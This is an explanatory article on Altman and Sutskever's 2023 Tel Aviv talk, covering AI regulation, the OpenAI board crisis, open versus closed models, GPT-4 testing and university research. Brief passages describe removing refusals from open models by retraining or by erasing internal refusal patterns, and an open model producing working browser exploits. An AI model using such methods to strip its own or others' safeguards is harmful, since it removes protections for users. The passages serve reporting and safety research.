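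The MONITOR Act is closest to the licensing Altman asked for in 2023, since companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Both it and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before staff could use them. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, an idea that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever raised in 2023. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

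The White House has moved faster. Its AI task force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This would introduce part of what OpenAI proposed, but only in the United States and without a treaty.

### The board removes Altman

The nonprofit board tested OpenAI's structure on 17 November 2023, when Sutskever and three independent directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors and Microsoft also applied pressure, and Altman was back within five days.

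Altman's answer in Tel Aviv depended on the board's legal power, but the board could not use that power against the people who did the work and the company that supplied the money and compute. During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Helen Toner, an independent director, replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever later testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at that point was "definitely" no.

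Sutskever gave this testimony on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

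Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked several of her accounts with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. The accusations could still be true, but these problems help explain why the directors had so little to show staff who demanded reasons.

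Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. That June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company chose Tel Aviv for one of its offices. Dovi Frances, the investor who had brought Sutskever to Israel in 2023, commented on the choice to Globes, saying that the visit had given Sutskever a taste of the local talent.

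Sutskever originally planned to release nothing before then, to spare his company the commercial pressure that OpenAI faced. Globes was probably wrong to describe his company as a non-profit, since investors had put in about $3 billion by 2025 and valued it at $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. The company had still released nothing when he spoke to Patel in November 2025.

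### Whether the split showed on stage

Globes later described the Tel Aviv event as an early sign of the division between Altman, who promoted AI, and Sutskever, who worried about it. Globes attributed Altman's dismissal to the same division, saying Sutskever thought Altman was taking OpenAI in too commercial a direction and doing too little about the risks.

On stage, however, Altman immediately agreed with Sutskever's warning about building a superintelligence that people cannot control. Both men had put their names to the plan for a world inspectorate. A month later, OpenAI made Sutskever co-leader of a team working on how to control superintelligence and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*. Observers that summer had good reason to think the two men agreed about the danger.

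The deposition suggests a different quarrel, over whether people could trust Altman to lead, though this overlapped with concerns about safety. The memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model needed a safety review, but Sutskever admitted that he knew of this only second-hand. Jan Leike, who led the superintelligence team with Sutskever, resigned the same week as he did in May 2024 and complained that the team had struggled to get compute. Sutskever had reasons to be careful in his testimony, since he still held a valuable stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

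Globes was right that the division already existed. Asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal, Sutskever answered "at least a year", so he was already considering it when the two spoke in Tel Aviv. He had no plan at that stage because he thought removal was impossible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He was waiting for the board to change, and had good reason not to share his doubts with the audience.

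## Open models, access to GPT-4 and the role of universities

Altman wanted to spare open-source developers from heavy regulation. Ishay Green, who researches open AI models, asked the first audience question: could an open model match GPT-4 without new technical advances, or did OpenAI have a "secret sauce"? He was installing Stable Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. "Am I wasting my time, tell me?" he asked. Analytics India Magazine reports that the question drew applause before anyone answered it.

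Sutskever thought an open model might match GPT-4 one day, but large companies would have something better by then. He said there would always be a gap, and that it might be growing, because each new network took more effort, engineering and research than the last. For the same reason, he expected fewer open models from "small groups of dedicated researchers" and more from large firms.

### Matching GPT-4

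Open models were far behind GPT-4 in June 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score. The original GPT-4 scores about 126. Falcon-40B, an open model released eleven days before the talk and three times the size of Green's, scores about 104. Its makers used little more than 1% of GPT-4's training compute.

The first open model to match GPT-4 is usually considered to be Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. *LLaMa* (Matuschak, 2024) compares the two on standard tests. Llama scored 88.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs, Llama scored 89% and GPT-4 67%. The date could arguably be slightly earlier, since Epoch AI gives Mixtral 8x22B, a French open model from April 2024, almost the same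 score as the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The smallest Llama 3.1 model had 8 billion parameters, fewer than Green's, and it also beat GPT-4 on HumanEval. That is one narrow test, but small models kept improving. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by a year or less. Green could not have run GPT-4 on his own computer in 2023, but he would not have had to wait long for a similar model.

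One participant in the online discussion *Things that confuse me about the current AI market* argued that Llama 3.1 405B proved there was no secret sauce, because Meta had used a simple design with no obvious advance on the methods behind GPT-3. Meta did use more compute, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations against Epoch AI's rough estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so it may have used techniques of its own, but Meta didn't need them.

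### The gap since then

Closed models have stayed ahead, as Sutskever predicted. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) had extended a trend line from a different index and found that the gap would close on about the same date. It dismissed this result because the average lag across 18 tests was still almost five months.

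By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B came out only 71 days behind GPT-4o, a better model than the original GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The 16 months is how long open developers took to reach the original GPT-4's level, which Meta then went well past.

It is less clear whether the gap has widened. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The gap rose from about 7 points to 8, but the margin of error on the later figure runs from 7 to 11, so there may have been no real change. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the 2026 lag becomes six months.

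In hacking skills, by contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models had been six to ten months behind and were now four to seven, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's figure for October 2026 was six to seven months. Sutskever said only that the gap "may" be increasing, and the evidence is inconclusive.

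Most of these figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. A likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Companies also withhold some of their strongest models, and no public comparison includes those.

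### Months, points and training cost

The gap between open and closed models can change in different directions when measured in months and in points. If the best closed model improves by *r* points a month and the best open model is *d* points behind, the lag is about *d*/*r* months. If *d* is 8 and *r* is 2, open models are four months behind. If closed models then start to improve by 4 points a month and open models stay four months behind, the gap doubles to 16 points. If the gap instead stays at 8 points, the lag falls to two months.

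Progress also comes in jumps. In June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was nine points behind the leader, which had just moved ahead. The lag grows by a day for every day without a new open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

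Training cost follows another path again, because developers who come later can use better methods and skip the leader's failed experiments. They can also train on the stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates show how much this can save:

| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 126 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
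| Falcon-40B (Technology Innovation Institute) | May 2023 | Open | 104 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | Open | 133 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 141 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Open | 146 | 4.2 × 10^24 |

Sutskever was right that leading would take ever more effort, but catching up has taken much less compute. DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within four points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the compute, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

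### Who makes open models

Even so, most small groups can't afford to follow. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Green's model. It leads the November 2026 comparison of open models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*オープンウェイトモデルの比較*), with a score of 46. Nearly all the other models on the list also come from companies, including Tencent, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba. An exception is K2 Horizon, which scores 18 and comes from an institute at a university in Abu Dhabi.

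Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, is the kind of firm Sutskever had in mind. DeepSeek fits less well, because it grew out of a hedge fund and was far smaller than Google or Meta when its R1 model became famous in January 2025. Moonshot is also a young company. Sutskever was right that small research groups would fall behind, but a firm with enough money and chips could keep up without being large.

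Companies make these models, so the supply depends on their business plans. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, only through its own service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, two years after giving away Llama 3.1.

### OpenAI's reasons for secrecy

Before the audience spoke, Cohen asked why OpenAI did not release more of its models. In Longport's version, Altman replied that it had released some and would release more, but that releasing everything was the wrong strategy. He said that existing models were primitive compared with those to come, and that giving everyone a very powerful AGI with serious drawbacks might be bad. He also said that OpenAI had published many of the key ideas behind language models.

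This explains why OpenAI might keep a future AGI closed, but not why it kept GPT-4 closed if GPT-4 was primitive. Sutskever had answered more frankly at Stanford in April 2023, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said that AI was in "the competitive phase" and that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason for secrecy, though he thought it would be later. He thought it would be "obviously irresponsible" to release, for example, an AI that could set up a biological research lab by itself, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He also gave the best argument for open models, which is that they stop a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology.

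OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and methods. Outsiders would find it hard to separate the two reasons because both support withholding the same information. By late 2026 the safety reason had become much stronger, at least for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The UK institute AISI calls the risk from releasing such models "persistent and irreversible", since nobody can recall the weights.

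Eran Toch, who heads Tel Aviv University's industrial engineering department, thought OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. He told Globes in June 2024 that it was founded to make open models for work on ethics and safety, but that a commercial company had grown inside it like a "parasite". He said "we got nothing" except a company selling products to Microsoft and Apple. "Nothing" is an exaggeration, given OpenAI's early research and the smaller models it had released, but Toch was right about language models. OpenAI had not released the weights of a new one since GPT-2 in 2019.

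In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* in 2025, Altman hinted at a change, and that August OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI thereby kept the promise Altman had made in Tel Aviv, but gave up little. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scores nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek was already giving away a model as good as gpt-oss-120b, so keeping a model of that quality closed no longer protected OpenAI from competition.

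None of this is open source in the strict sense. The standard definition requires a full account of the training data, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with one.

### Testing GPT-4 and access to it

As a compromise, Cohen suggested that OpenAI share models with selected scientists instead of the whole world. Altman replied that OpenAI had spent nearly eight months studying GPT-4 and making it safe, with outside auditors and a red team of 50 scientists who attacked the system to find its failures.

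OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* broadly supports these figures. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI started recruiting outside experts that month. It released the model on 14 March 2023, so the testing took about seven months. More than 50 experts took part, though they included specialists in law, education and industry as well as scientists. They found that an early version could help plan attacks and produce hate speech. OpenAI acknowledged that it had recruited mostly people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that many risks remained.

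Cohen had proposed that scientists have their own access, which would have let them choose their questions and check the company's claims. With the red team, OpenAI chose the testers and the subjects, and wanted the testers to find faults before a launch. The closest available option was a programme through which academics could apply for computing power and use of OpenAI's most advanced models.

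Another audience member asked how the models inside OpenAI differed from those the public could use. One of the speakers replied that the public already had GPT-4, except for its ability to read images, and that OpenAI was researching the next model. He expected the gap to grow because more capable models would need longer testing. The gap has not clearly grown. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it about four months later, in April 2025, although it may have had the model for some time before announcing it.

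### The base model before it was "lobotomised"

Someone also asked what GPT-4's base model had been like before OpenAI "lobotomised" it. Analytics India Magazine says the question got no satisfactory answer, but OpenAI had already published much of the answer.

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as if writing an exam. To turn GPT-4 into an assistant, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model's weights so that it produces more of the answers the second model rates highly. If people prefer a polite refusal over instructions for building a weapon, the language model learns to refuse such requests.

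This training took away very little of GPT-4's knowledge. The base model and the finished one did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, and the finished one did better on measures of factual accuracy. But the training made the model less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of its answers, about 80% of them are right, and the base model was close to this standard.

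"Lobotomised" is therefore mostly the wrong word, though users did lose access to answers the model could still have given. OpenAI's expert testers found the base model so hard to use that the company gave them an early version that already followed instructions but had few safeguards. Anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to remove the refusals, which is one reason safety training protects closed models better.

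### Universities and the measurement problem

Sutskever told Cohen that universities had lost their lead in AI because they had less compute and usually lacked an engineering culture. But he thought they could still make dramatic contributions by studying what companies had built. He compared deep learning to alchemy because developers combine data and computing power and get intelligence without knowing how it works. He said nobody could even properly measure how good the results were, and that researchers could make progress on this without a huge cluster of computers.

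One speaker added that academics cared too much about publishing many papers and too little about the most important problems. Hayadan attributes this to Altman. In Longport's version, the speaker says he has been somewhat away from academia lately, which sounds more like Sutskever, since Altman left college without a degree.

Measurement is still a problem. In November 2025 Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models did very well on hard tests but could get stuck on simple work. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He suspected that companies were designing their training around the tests.

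University researchers have helped to explain why the tests mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, reviewed 445 tests of language models. Many did not clearly define the ability they were supposed to measure, and only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The study supports Sutskever's point because it needed 29 expert reviewers but hardly any computing power. However, it identifies problems more than it solves them. Organisations outside universities, such as Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, now do much of the practical measuring.

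Research on how neural networks work has also advanced without a giant computing cluster. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single pattern of activity inside the network, which researchers could erase to make a model comply. The Munich group found several independent patterns.

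They could do this only because other companies had released their models' weights. Someone who uses GPT-4 through OpenAI's service sees its answers but not the activity inside the network that produces them. Sutskever was inviting universities to solve the mysteries of neural networks while OpenAI kept GPT-4, its most interesting network, closed. OpenAI's access programme for academics did not change that.
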